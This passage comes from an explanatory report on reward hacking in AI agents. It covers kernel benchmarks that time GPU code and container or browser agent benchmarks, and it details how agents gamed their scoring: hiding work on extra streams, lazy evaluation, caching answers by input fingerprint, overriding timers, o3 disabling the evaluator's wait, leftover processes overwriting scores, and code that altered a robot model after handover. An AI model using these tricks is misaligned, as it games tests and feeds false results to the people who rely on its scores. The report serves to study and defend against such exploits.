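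The other case is a physical circuit that was supposed to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles. Evolution produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough over that time to earn credit for steadiness. The researchers saw the frequency fluctuating rapidly on an oscilloscope. A longer measurement would have removed the credit for steadiness, but the circuit would still have earned some credit because the score also rewarded any output at all, even noise.

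The count of three also leaves out two cases of tampering. GenProg once produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scorer then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves mathematical programs, found the correct answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Neither would have worked if the scorer had used a copy of the answers made before the run. In that sense both cases pass the test, but they are left out because the program created the gap itself, as with the disabled timer in the first section.

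### Rare or rarely reported

Timing exploits are probably rare in games and simulators, because most of these environments wait while the agent chooses an action, and many compute the reward in the same step as the new state. Even where a gap exists, the agent can exploit it only if it can predict when the state will be read for the reward and gain something by changing the state just before or after.

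Still, the count is probably low in large part because cases go unreported. Krakovna's list grew from 30 to around 60 examples in its first two years, then gained about two in the next four. The newest work in the 2024 copy dates from 2021, although researchers kept training agents after that. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the list, attributes one batch of new submissions to a burst of attention, which suggests that the total depends largely on how many people are thinking about the list.

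Visible failures also make better stories. A creature that topples over is funny on video, and Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating. A reward computed from a value one step out of date is not visible. Ofria noticed the organisms' trick because replication rates were supposed to stay flat, and the Minecraft trick stood out because it stopped the agent from learning anything else. An exploit that only raised the score would look like progress, as it did at first in StarCraft. Researchers who find an exploit may also just fix the bug and carry on, which Lehman and colleagues say is what usually happens with such surprises.

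Published accounts often lack the detail needed to apply the test. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an agent learned to repeatedly jump off the edge of the platform and lure an enemy into following it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent earns enough points to win an extra life each time. The game could fail to count a lost life because of the order in which it updates its state, but an extra life earned with points would not require a bug. Neither account gives the order of updates.

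Three in 100 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents find timing exploits, and it comes mostly from environments that pause while the agent chooses an action. A timing gap can be much easier to find when the reward is itself a measurement of time, as happened during the training of CUDA-L1.

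## Benchmarks that time code: work done outside the measured interval

When the reward is a running time, the scoring program reads a clock when the work starts and again when it ends. An agent gains if some of the work happens before the first reading or after the second. Agents that write code for graphics processors have done both. Some have also written programs that do no work and pass because the right answer was already in memory.

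The programs in question are kernels, small routines that run on a graphics processor and do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Each task has a reference program written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and the agent has to write a faster one with the same output. The usual reward is the speedup:

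speedup = (time of the reference program) / (measured time of the new program)

The speedup ratio grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero. A program that does 99 percent of its work outside the measured interval appears 100 times faster, whereas most real improvements are small. The final version of *CUDA-L1*, the kernel-writing system from the first section, has a median speedup of 1.42.

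### How the clock works

A computer's main processor puts work for the graphics processor in a queue, called a stream, and continues its own program without waiting for that work to finish. This is called asynchronous execution. If the evaluator (the benchmark's scoring program) reads the main processor's clock before and after calling a kernel, it may measure only the time taken to queue the work.

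Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately* explains the standard remedy, which is to place markers called events in the stream along with the work. The GPU records the time when it reaches each event. The guide also explains why a kernel needs a warm-up run. In its example, a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds on the first call and 22.4 on the second, because the first call had to load the library code. Evaluators therefore usually run a submission before timing it, which gives the submission a chance to do some of its work in advance.

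KernelBench's original timing code put a start event in the main stream, launched the program, put a stop event in the same stream, and then synchronised, which makes the main processor wait until all outstanding work has finished. The table follows two programs through these steps. Both need 10 milliseconds of computation, but one runs it on a second stream. The times are invented for illustration.

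| Step | Work on the main stream | Work on a second stream |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | Clock reads 0 ms | Clock reads 0 ms |
| Launch | 10 ms of work joins the main stream | 10 ms of work joins the second stream |
| Stop event | Waits behind the work, so the clock reads 10 ms | Has nothing in front of it, so the clock reads 0.1 ms |
| Synchronise | Everything finishes by 10 ms | Everything finishes by 10 ms |
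| Output check | Correct | Correct |
| Measured time | 10 ms | 0.1 ms |

The synchronisation comes after the stop event, so it ensures that the output is complete when the evaluator checks it but doesn't affect the measured time. Without it, the second program might fail the output check because its answer wasn't ready.

### Work moved after the clock stops

The 82 programs behind the false 18-fold speedup in *CUDA-L1* ran their work on extra streams, outside the measured interval. If the 18 is a plain average and the other 168 programs ran at about the reference's speed, the 82 must have appeared roughly 50 times faster than the reference, though their actual speed had not changed.

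The training method may have helped the trick spread. Each prompt in *CUDA-L1* shows the model two earlier programs with their scores, chosen to favour high scorers, and asks it to explain why the better one is faster. A program with a false score could reappear as an example to learn from. The model didn't need to read the evaluator's timing code to find the loophole, since the prompt doesn't include it.

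The same thing can happen without an obvious second stream. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel tasks and the exploits that agents tried on it. In some submissions, a background thread on the main processor did the work. In one, the agent used a CUDA graph, a feature that records a sequence of operations once and replays it with little overhead. The recording pass computed the answer and filled the output, but the kernel ran on a stream that wasn't being recorded. The recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing, and the evaluator checked the output left over from the first pass. The paper calls this variant "particularly sophisticated", though a programmer could make the same mistake by forgetting to pass on one setting, and training would reward it whether or not it was deliberate.

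Lazy evaluation delays the work further. The program returns an object that looks like the answer but contains only the inputs and instructions for combining them. After the clock stops, the evaluator compares the object with the reference answer. The comparison needs actual numbers, so it triggers the computation, which produces the right answer. According to *CUDA-L1*, users on GitHub discovered this exploit.

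Both tricks pass the counterfactual test for a timing exploit, because their advantage would disappear if the evaluator stopped the clock only when the finished numbers were in memory. Another trick in the same training run, reducing the batch size or other dimensions set by the task, does not pass. Programs that used it solved a smaller problem, so they would look fast on an accurate clock too.

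### The CUDA-L1 repairs and what they leave open

The prompt in *CUDA-L1* told the model to run its code in full every time, not to reuse earlier results, and to keep the task's dimensions unchanged. The paper reports that prompting alone did not stop the timing exploit, and describes five fixes to the evaluator and the training procedure.

The first makes the main stream wait for every other stream that the program uses before the stop event, so using a second stream gains nothing. However, the printed code waits only for streams on a list, so it misses any that aren't listed. Waiting for the whole graphics processor would need no list, but would still miss work that a background thread hasn't queued yet. Lin and colleagues instead count active threads and forbid multiple streams. As a result, a submission can't always use the same methods as the benchmark's own baseline. Lin and colleagues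 accept this because large language-model kernels gain little from extra streams. According to *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), the benchmark has since replaced event timers with a tracing tool that records when each kernel runs, on any stream.

The second repair is a set of five checks on the output, made before the clock stops, to rule out lazy evaluation:

- It is a tensor, PyTorch's standard array of numbers.
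- It is an ordinary tensor and not a modified subtype.
- It is on the right device.
- It has memory allocated to it.
- Its memory address is valid.

These checks confirm that storage exists for the answer, but not that the answer has been written there, so an ordinary tensor that another stream will fill a moment later passes all five. The second check, as printed, is also flawed because it compares the type's name, and a modified subtype named "Tensor" would pass. Lin and colleagues compare the type itself.

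The third repair is a second language model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps. The fourth is a database of known hacks, from which the system retrieves the three cases most similar to each suspicious program and shows them to the checking model. An exploit that raises the score only modestly does not trigger an inspection, and a new kind of exploit has no close match in the database. Some code is also hard to review. Lin and colleagues saw submissions that hid compiled machine code inside a long text string.

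The last repair limits how much a very high score can influence training. The system subtracts the mean reward μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and cuts off the result at 1.5 in either direction:

smoothed reward = clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5)

If the mean speedup is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, a real 3-fold speedup gets a smoothed reward of 0.25. A false 18-fold speedup would get 4, but the limit reduces this to 1.5. That is still six times the reward for the real speedup, so training continues to favour the exploit, only less strongly. Every speedup above 8-fold, real or false, also gets the same reward. *CUDA-L1* justifies the limit of 1.5 by arguing that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but in the formula 1.5 is a number of standard deviations. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* uses the same limit of 1.5 standard deviations,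 calculated over the last 100 rewards, and also caps the reward at a 3-fold speedup. Its stated purpose is to keep abnormal timings from distorting training.

*CUDA-L1* also guards against random timing error. It times each program for 30 minutes and takes the median of seven averages. Any speedup above 3, or more than twice the previous best, must be reproduced within 10 percent on a different graphics processor of the same type. These checks don't catch a program that does work outside the measured interval, because its false speedup recurs on every run and every machine.

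### Work moved before the clock starts

Benchmarks run the same program many times to get a stable average. An agent can exploit this repetition by writing a program that computes the answer once, stores it, and returns the stored copy on every later run.

Some *CUDA-L1* programs stored their results under the memory address of the input. When a new input occupied an old address, they returned the old answer. In a few cases the old answer passed, because the evaluator accepts any output within a certain tolerance of the reference. This may have happened because some KernelBench tasks have outputs that barely change with the input. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had filtered out 43 tasks for this and other faults. One of them took the average of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up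 to 1. The average is therefore 1/n whatever the input, so an old answer would still be correct.

Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each timed run and shift their addresses by 256 bytes, so a program can't use an input's address to look up a stored result. But the copies contain the same numbers, so a program can still look up the result using those.

An agent did this in July 2026 in a contest run by GPU MODE, an online community for graphics-processor programming. Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, gives a first-hand account; Twinkle is the AI agent that wrote the program for its user. The task was eigendecomposition, which means finding a matrix Q of eigenvectors and a list L of eigenvalues for a symmetric matrix A. The evaluator checked three equations:

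AQ = Q·diag(L),  A = Q·diag(L)·Qᵀ,  QᵀQ = I

The benchmark first ran the submission untimed on copies of the inputs and checked the answers. It then timed the submission in the same process on inputs with the same contents. Twinkle's program used 256 evenly spaced numbers from each matrix as a fingerprint. If the fingerprint was new, the program solved the problem and saved the answer. If it had seen the fingerprint before, as in the timed run, it returned the saved answer.

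The program scored 1.203 milliseconds, most of which it spent computing the fingerprint. Second place scored 7.100 milliseconds, and Twinkle's best program without stored answers took 29.932 milliseconds. The evaluator cleared the graphics processor's cache between runs, but not the ordinary program memory where the answers were stored.

Every output was correct, so checking the three equations would not have caught the trick. Starting the clock before the first, untimed run would have caught it, because the measurement would then have included the real computation. The program also had a fault that the contest never exposed, which was that if two different matrices matched at all 256 sampled positions, it would return the answer for the wrong one.

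The contest was about computing new answers, though Twinkle points out that storing answers is sensible in a service whose users keep asking about the same matrix. The organisers had removed the entry by the time the account appeared. Twinkle proposes giving the program a new matrix for every timed run. A secret matrix is not enough if the evaluator repeats it, because the program would store the answer during the first timed run and reuse it in the others.

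### One launch for fifteen calls

An earlier GPU MODE contest, on grouped matrix multiplication, timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. A winning strategy was to do all 15 jobs in one call. *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, by nataliakokoromyti, describes a February 2026 submission that did this. It used the first 15 calls to collect information about the inputs. After that, a single launch handled all 15 problems, and the other 14 calls returned results from a table.

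That description implies that the reported time is about one fifteenth of the actual time per call. The measurements in Kernelboard (2026) show a much smaller gain, because the single launch still does all the arithmetic.

| Test case | One ordinary call | One launch for all 15 | Reported time per call | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with the exploit forced on | 55.49 μs | 770.43 μs | 51.36 μs | 1.08 |
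| 2 | 39.23 μs | 345.98 μs | 23.07 μs | 1.70 |
| 3 | 21.34 μs | 126.98 μs | 8.47 μs | 2.52 |
| 4 | 18.75 μs | 72.51 μs | 4.83 μs | 3.88 |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding repeated start-up time. Kernelboard found that a launch took about 19.5 microseconds with almost no work and only 31 microseconds with 240 blocks of work. Combining 15 calls into one launch incurs the start-up time once instead of 15 times. The exploit gains little on the largest problem, and the agent's code switched it off for problems of that size.

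Unlike the eigensolver, this program did all its work inside the measured interval. Timing each call separately and averaging would give the same result, with one slow call and 14 that take almost no time. The gap exists because the evaluator checked the outputs only after all 15 calls. If the evaluator gives the program new inputs for each call, the program can't start the combined launch until it has received the last input, so the first 14 calls return before their answers exist. An evaluator that checked each answer as its call returned would reject those 14. The behaviour therefore passes the counterfactual test, provided the contest's designers wanted 15 independent calls. For someone who only needs 15 products as soon as possible, the combined launch is an improvement.

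An earlier repair copied and shuffled the inputs so that programs could not recognise an input by its identity, but this submission could also match inputs by shape. A later repair by nataliakokoromyti timed each call separately, made the processor wait between calls, and checked every answer. It also fixed an indentation error that had made the evaluator check only the last of the 15 answers.

The new check inflated the measured time. Another contributor, G-structure, ran it on a legitimate kernel and measured 266 microseconds instead of about 23, so most of the measured time came from the check itself. G-structure proposed a faster test based on a fingerprint of the output. The evaluator samples a few hundred output values right after one or two randomly chosen calls return, then samples the same positions again at the end. If the values have changed, the program filled in the answer after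 the call returned. This test caught the exploit and raised the measured time to only 26.6 microseconds. It assumes that all the work is on one stream, so it also needs a rule against extra streams.

A third contributor suggested moving the evaluator's main loop from Python to C++, which has less overhead and makes it harder for a submission to interfere. The suggestion became GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench*, a timing library that treats every submission as a possible attack. It starts checking the results as soon as it can after the kernel, in random order, so a program that is still running has little time to fill them in.

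### Work never done

A program can also pass without doing any computation, timed or untimed. Graphics processors reuse memory, so the space a program allocates for its output holds whatever was last stored there. If the evaluator has just run the reference program and released its output, that space may contain the right answer. A program that returns the space unchanged can then pass the output check in almost no time. The Scaling Intelligence Lab includes this in its list of common KernelBench hacks.

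More accurate timing would not catch such a program, because it does no work to time. The error is a stale read in the output check, where numbers left in memory by the reference program are mistaken for the new program's answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) fixes this by keeping the reference output in memory until the check is over, so that the new program can't receive the same space. But this can leave the answer where a program could search for it and find it, as the o3 model did in the case below. Overwriting the output space with meaningless values before each run would close the gap without that side effect.

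Wafer, a company that works on kernel generation, found a related fault on AMD hardware. A kernel read past the end of its allotted memory and picked up whatever was there, which varied from run to run but not always by enough to exceed the tolerance. Wafer now runs each kernel more than once and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. An empty program could still pass this test if the same old answer stayed in memory each time.

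The most public failure of this kind also involved leftover results. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company had already discarded some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. Users then tested the published kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*.

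Import AI (2025) reports that a user who examined the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana confirmed this, apologised and said it would revise its paper. Sakana didn't explain in its statement how the memory fault worked, so only the discarded early results clearly involved reading old output. The company had published more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could find the problem within days.

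Other agents call existing code instead of writing their own. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack seen in training, including a kernel that copies its input unchanged, one whose result the program ignores, and one that the program never calls. In each case PyTorch does the actual computation and the timer measures it accurately, so these aren't timing exploits, but they complicate the fix for empty programs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, gives credit only if it detects the submitted kernel running during the test. A kernel that runs but does nothing useful would satisfy that rule, so the benchmark also checks whether the program has passed the task to an existing library.

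### Switching off the wait

All of these exploits leave the evaluator's code unchanged, unlike the tampering case from the first section. There, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a fast kernel for prefix sums, or running totals. Its submission searched the chain of active function calls for the evaluator's own answer, returned that answer, and switched off the evaluator's wait for the graphics processor.

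According to the comments in o3's code, which METR published, if the program finds the evaluator's answer, it returns that answer and does no work on the graphics processor. If not, it turns the waiting function back on, runs a real kernel, waits for the kernel to finish and turns the function off again. Someone who tried the program outside the benchmark would see a working kernel.

Restoring the wait would barely have changed the score, so the evaluator had to keep its answer where the program couldn't access it. METR found that o3 usually identified this kind of behaviour as contrary to what users wanted.

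Other agents have replaced the timer itself. Lin and colleagues found submissions that overrode the function for calculating elapsed time so that it returned a small number. Their evaluator compares the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after the submission runs. This catches a replacement that is still in place at the second check, but a program could in principle swap a function and restore it between the two checks. Running the clock in a separate process would avoid this problem.

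### How often agents do this

Published rates range from less than 1 percent to nearly three quarters, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | Generated programs that hid work on extra streams | 32.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Agent submissions flagged for any exploit | 14.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Submissions with altered timers, hidden streams or stored outputs | 7.4% |
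| Baslak and colleagues | Hacked contest submissions, before and after a new defence | 3.45%, then 0.37% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | KernelBench optimisations that improved the visible score but not a hidden one | 73.8% |

In Lin and colleagues' breakdown of 589 flagged submissions, 134 altered timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 returned stored outputs, together about half of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was computing with 16-bit numbers where the task required 32-bit ones. This does make the code faster, though less accurate, so a better clock would not remove the gain.

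*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports the highest rate of hacking and uses the broadest definition, which covers any gain on tests the agents could see without a gain on hidden tests. That includes timing exploits, but also kernels tuned so closely to the visible tests that they were no faster elsewhere. The rate rose from 26.4 percent after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Asking agents to review their own work lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some set-ups, but did not consistently help on a second benchmark, ALE-Bench, and sometimes made hacking more common.

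The contest figures come from *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, in which Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues tracked 182,798 submissions to three AMD contests over 32 days. Their defence combined fixed rules, checks for physically impossible speeds, and a language model whose reliable findings became new rules. Hacked submissions fell from 4,889 of 141,800 to 152 of 40,998. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons as the contests went on. If they also used the defence to count hacked submissions, the second count excludes any it missed.

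Even a low rate of hacking per submission can ruin a benchmark, because developers usually keep the fastest program. Suppose 2.5 percent of attempts hide work on another stream, the rate Lin and colleagues found, and a developer keeps the fastest of 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt uses the trick is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72 percent, and that program will probably look the fastest. This may partly explain why longer optimisation produces more hacking.

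Access to the scoring code probably matters too. METR found reward hacking of all kinds in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, its general set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder. GPU MODE also publishes its evaluation code, and Twinkle began storing answers after reading it closely. Hiding the code would make such exploits harder to plan, but the *CUDA-L1* model found the extra-stream loophole from scores alone.

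## Agents in containers, browsers and desktops: what changes between the last action and the check

Most tasks for language-model agents are not timed. The agent works on a real or simulated computer, and when it stops, a program called the verifier checks the result and sets the score. The computer keeps running before the check, which can come seconds or minutes later. During that time, programs finish, pages refresh, and anything the agent started may still be running.

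Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the documentation of a common framework for running such tasks, defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. A container is a disposable, closed-off environment with its own files and programs. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, divide each run into six phases:

1. Setup puts the environment into its starting state, or resets it after an earlier run.
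2. In the agent phase, the agent reads, runs commands and changes files.
3. The handover passes the agent's result to the verifier.
4. In outcome computation, the verifier runs its tests or compares the final state with a goal.
5. In reward collection, the framework reads the verifier's score and records it.
6. Release makes logs, scores or feedback available, sometimes to later runs.

At each boundary, the next phase may start from a different state than the designer had in mind.

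### Checking a file and then using it

The first section introduced time of check to time of use as a change after the check. Suppose, for example, that a print service can read every file on a computer but should print only files its user is allowed to read. It checks that the user may read report.txt, then opens report.txt and prints it. Between the check and the opening, someone can make that name point to a different file, which the service then prints without checking.

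*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard repairs. The program can open the file once and do everything through that connection, which stays attached to the same file even if the name later points to a different one. Or it can merge the check and the use into one operation, so nothing can happen between them.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers applying this idea to language-model agents. In one of them, Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. In 56 of the tasks, the agent reads something and later acts as if it were unchanged. Merging two such steps into one cut the time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all their defences combined, the share of runs containing the flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference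 of about three tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that change while the agent is planning. In one test, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that select a button by its identity often still worked when the layout shifted, unlike those that click on screen coordinates, but both kinds failed when the price changed. The proposed defence monitors the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything changes, which shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

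In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) between the screenshot and the resulting click. The sample was ten tasks with one model, so these figures are only a rough guide.

In all three studies the agent is the victim, but during scoring the agent or something it left running can change the state after the verifier checks it.

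### Starting states that are too early or too late

In one task from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the agent must paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. The setup program opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. This works only if the word processor has finished loading, and on some cloud machines the first launch took a minute. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that such timing faults broke the setup of several tasks. The benchmark's developers made the file-opening step wait until the file is open, and tuned the other delays to each type of machine. The tuned delays could still fail on slower hardware.

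An agent gains nothing from this kind of gap. It may follow the instruction and still fail because the starting state the verifier relies on never existed. Live websites cause the same problem as they change over months. One OSWorld task relied on a website's option to export results as a file, which the site later removed. The verifier's expected answer was correct when it was written, so comparing against it now is a stale read.

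The starting state can also contain material from after the point where the task is meant to begin. Many coding tasks rewind a public project to just before a bug fix and ask the agent to fix the bug. A carelessly prepared copy still contains the fix in its later history. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed that history, blocked the network and gave several models 20 hard tasks. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the disk, mostly on the hardest tasks.

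Gui's most severe category includes listing the installed software, which engineers also do for ordinary reasons, so the counts may overstate the problem. A fix copied from later history passes the tests whenever the verifier runs them, so copying it is not a timing exploit. The repair is to remove the later history during setup.

### What outlives the agent

A background process started by an agent can keep running after the agent has finished. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark of 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same code. Before releasing it, they attacked their own verifiers. In one task, a leftover background process overwrote the file that held the score, and the step passed. This is a timing exploit because the overwrite would not have changed the result if the framework had read the score at the moment the verifier computed it.

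The verifiers in Multi-step SWE now end the agent's processes before computing the reward, and they run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files. In the affected task, the score is sent through a channel that the agent can't write to. *FrontierSWE*, another coding benchmark, runs the agent and then the verifier in the same environment, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026).

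*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further and ends all the agent's processes after each command. Nothing can then run unobserved between commands, but an agent that normally keeps one command-line session open loses it each time.

In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added an option to score in a separate container that receives only the files the task's author has listed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates the first draft of that list by running a known solution and recording which files it changes. Software from the AI company Prime Intellect removes the agent's whole environment before the separate scoring begins.

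A verifier in another container can't see running processes. If the task is to start a web server and keep it running, a copy of the server's files doesn't show whether the server is up. The designer then has to check the live machine or have the verifier start the server again from the files, but restarting it doesn't test whether the agent left it running.

A separate container also does not stop submitted code from acting after the handover. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program also contained code to rewrite the description of the robot, which was intact at the handover, once the verifier ran the program. The change made the robot's parts almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would satisfy the physics checks. The agent would lose this advantage if the verifier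 checked the movements against its own earlier copy of the description.

### Late pages, lost order and missing results

In web tasks, the verifier can read either the page or the database behind it, and the two can differ for a while. A page may show an order as saved before the database contains it, or keep showing an old value after the database has changed. *WebArena Verified*, a re-evaluation of a web benchmark with 812 tasks, checks the state behind the page whenever a task is supposed to change something. The result then doesn't depend on what the page displays, but an honest agent can still fail if the verifier reads the database before the last change arrives. A dishonest agent would gain from the lag only where the page reports success for a change that the database later rejects.

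Some tasks require events to happen in a certain order, which a check can't recover from the final state alone. In one of Ghosh's tasks, an agent has to replace a leaked access key by creating a new one, moving every service to it, and then revoking the old one. An agent that revokes the old key too soon cuts off any service still using it, yet the final state can look the same as after a careful replacement. Ghosh's simulated cloud therefore records which services still hold a key when the agent revokes it.

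The task also forbids opening certain files that contain other services' secrets. Agents opened them in 11 of 24 runs while searching the whole project for the leaked key. Reading a file leaves the final state unchanged, so a verifier that checked only that state would have missed these violations. When Ghosh added a paragraph repeating the rule and explaining that searching a file counts as opening it, the number fell to 0 of 24.

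In Ghosh's other task, the agent must report honestly whether its tests passed. The verifier accepts only a test run on the final version of the code, so a pass from before the last edit is stale, even if it was accurate at the time.

Final-state checks miss some things for reasons other than timing. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) shows that a run in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, can send the same payment request twice and still pass. The duplicate stays in the stored data, so the verifier could detect it with an additional check. Running the existing check at another time or in another container would not help.

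The verifier can also run out of time before it has a result. If the framework treats a missing result as a pass, a submission that stalls the tests scores better than one that fails them. This is a timing exploit if the tests would have failed a minute later, because waiting removes the gain. If they would never finish, the case resembles the paused Tetris game, because there is no later result. Zeng and colleagues give zero in both cases, and also if the code doesn't build or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should.

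### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Zheng and colleagues' BenchShield system checks whether a run's score can be trusted. It searches the task's files before the run for routes to an undeserved reward, then uses records from the surrounding infrastructure to determine whether the agent took one. Both parts rely on seven conditions.

The scheme has no separate category for timing, so the last column of the table shows where the timing problems described above would fall.

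| Condition | What it requires | Related timing problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | Later history left in a project |
| 2. Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the verifier | A leftover process that changes the verifier's files |
| 3. Handover | Only declared results reach the verifier | An undeclared file that changes after the agent has finished |
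| 4. Reward source | The score comes from the verifier's own output | A score overwritten before the framework reads it |
| 5. Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests never count as passes | A timeout counted as a pass |
| 6. Release and reset | Logs, feedback, snapshots and leftover state don't contaminate other runs | State left from an earlier run |
| 7. Meaning | An accepted result is what the designer intended | A required order of actions, or a state read before it settled |

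To find problems before a run, BenchShield builds a graph of the task's files and programs, linked by operations such as reading, writing and handing over. It then attaches labels for four kinds of influence (control by the agent, protected information, failure, and stale state) and spreads them along the links. If a file left by one run can reach a later run, the stale label spreads to that run, and BenchShield reports a breach of the sixth condition. If a failure label reaches the point where the framework accepts a result, it reports a breach of the fifth.

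The rules behind this come from a small formal model of the six phases, written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change step by step. A model-checking program searched the model's possible states and confirmed that safe configurations never violate the first six conditions, that an honest run can still finish, and that switching off a protection produces a violation. This checked only the model, not any real benchmark. The seventh condition depends on the task's purpose, so BenchShield leaves it to language-model reviewers.

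The model tracks the order of events but not how long they take. A forbidden write to the verifier's files is a violation whether it comes a millisecond or an hour after the handover. But if a page takes two more seconds to save an order and the verifier reads it after one second, every event is permitted and in the right order. BenchShield's structural checks would miss that gap, so a designer still needs a timeline with durations.

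### What 456 reviewed runs contain

Zheng and colleagues also collected 456 trajectories, or full records of runs, from three public benchmarks. Three people independently reviewed each one, and the team settled disagreements afterwards. They found reward hacking in 314 trajectories, or 69 percent.

That is a share of the reviewed set, so it is weak evidence of how often agents hack in general. The collection draws on more than 31,000 public runs, of which 31,482 come from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. These benchmarks supplied only 73 of the reviewed trajectories. The other 383 come from public checks run by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. Reward hacking appeared in 62 of the 73 SkillsBench and ClawsBench trajectories, which is 0.2 percent of the 31,482 runs. This is a minimum, because the rest of those runs are not in the reviewed set.

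The collection also includes exploits that someone deliberately provoked and attempts that failed. The benchmarks' own records could almost never show whether an attempt had affected the reward.

The reviewers divided the hacking into 419 episodes, each a separate route to the reward, and 80 runs contained more than one episode. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 percent. The second figure leaves out attempts that never succeeded, so the gap between them is not the typical time from attempt to success. In most cases, the agent had done legitimate work before it tried to hack.

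Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that neither a scan of the initial state nor a check of the final answer catches the exploit. A scan can still find the underlying weakness, because most of the weaknesses that agents used existed before the run began. Among those the reviewers could classify, the most common was that the agent could write to files the verifier relied on. BenchShield, working only from the task's files over five attempts per task, recovered 77 to 100 percent of the complete routes, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner, recovered 23 to 94 percent.

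### How many episodes depended on order

In 110 of the 419 episodes (26 percent), the agent used one weakness to get in and another to turn that access into a score. In 24 of these, it gained control of something that belonged to the verifier and then supplied a false score. In another 21, the same kind of control led to a failure that counted as a pass, and in 13, an undeclared input led to such a failure. The order mattered because the second weakness was useful only after the agent had exploited the first.

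The 26 percent figure doesn't measure how many exploits depend on timing. An agent can change a verifier's file early in a run and collect a false score at the end, even though nothing changes between a check and its use. An exploit with a single weakness can also depend entirely on timing, as with the leftover process that overwrote a score. Counting the failures that were scored as passes wouldn't give the share of timing exploits either, because the fifth condition covers crashes and malformed output as well as timeouts.

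The robot program shows how a timing exploit can end up in an unexpected category. The agent only wrote a file that the task had asked for, and the change to the robot came later, when the verifier ran that file. None of the agent's own actions broke the first six conditions, so BenchShield attributed the exploit to the agent under the seventh condition, after an automated reviewer had read the program and its edits. To count the timing exploits, someone would have to apply the counterfactual test to each of the 419 episodes.

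### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues then asked which of these episodes standard isolation measures would have prevented. They grouped the episodes into 178 task packages, each of which is one version of a task with its files. A package counts as exposed on a condition if an agent exploited a weakness of that kind, and as fixed only if the measure blocks every such episode.

| Measure, used alone | Exposed packages it fixes |
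|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82–95% on conditions 1 to 4 |
| Hide the verifier's files until scoring | Most of the same gain on condition 1 |
| Run the agent under an account with few privileges | About half on conditions 1 and 2 |
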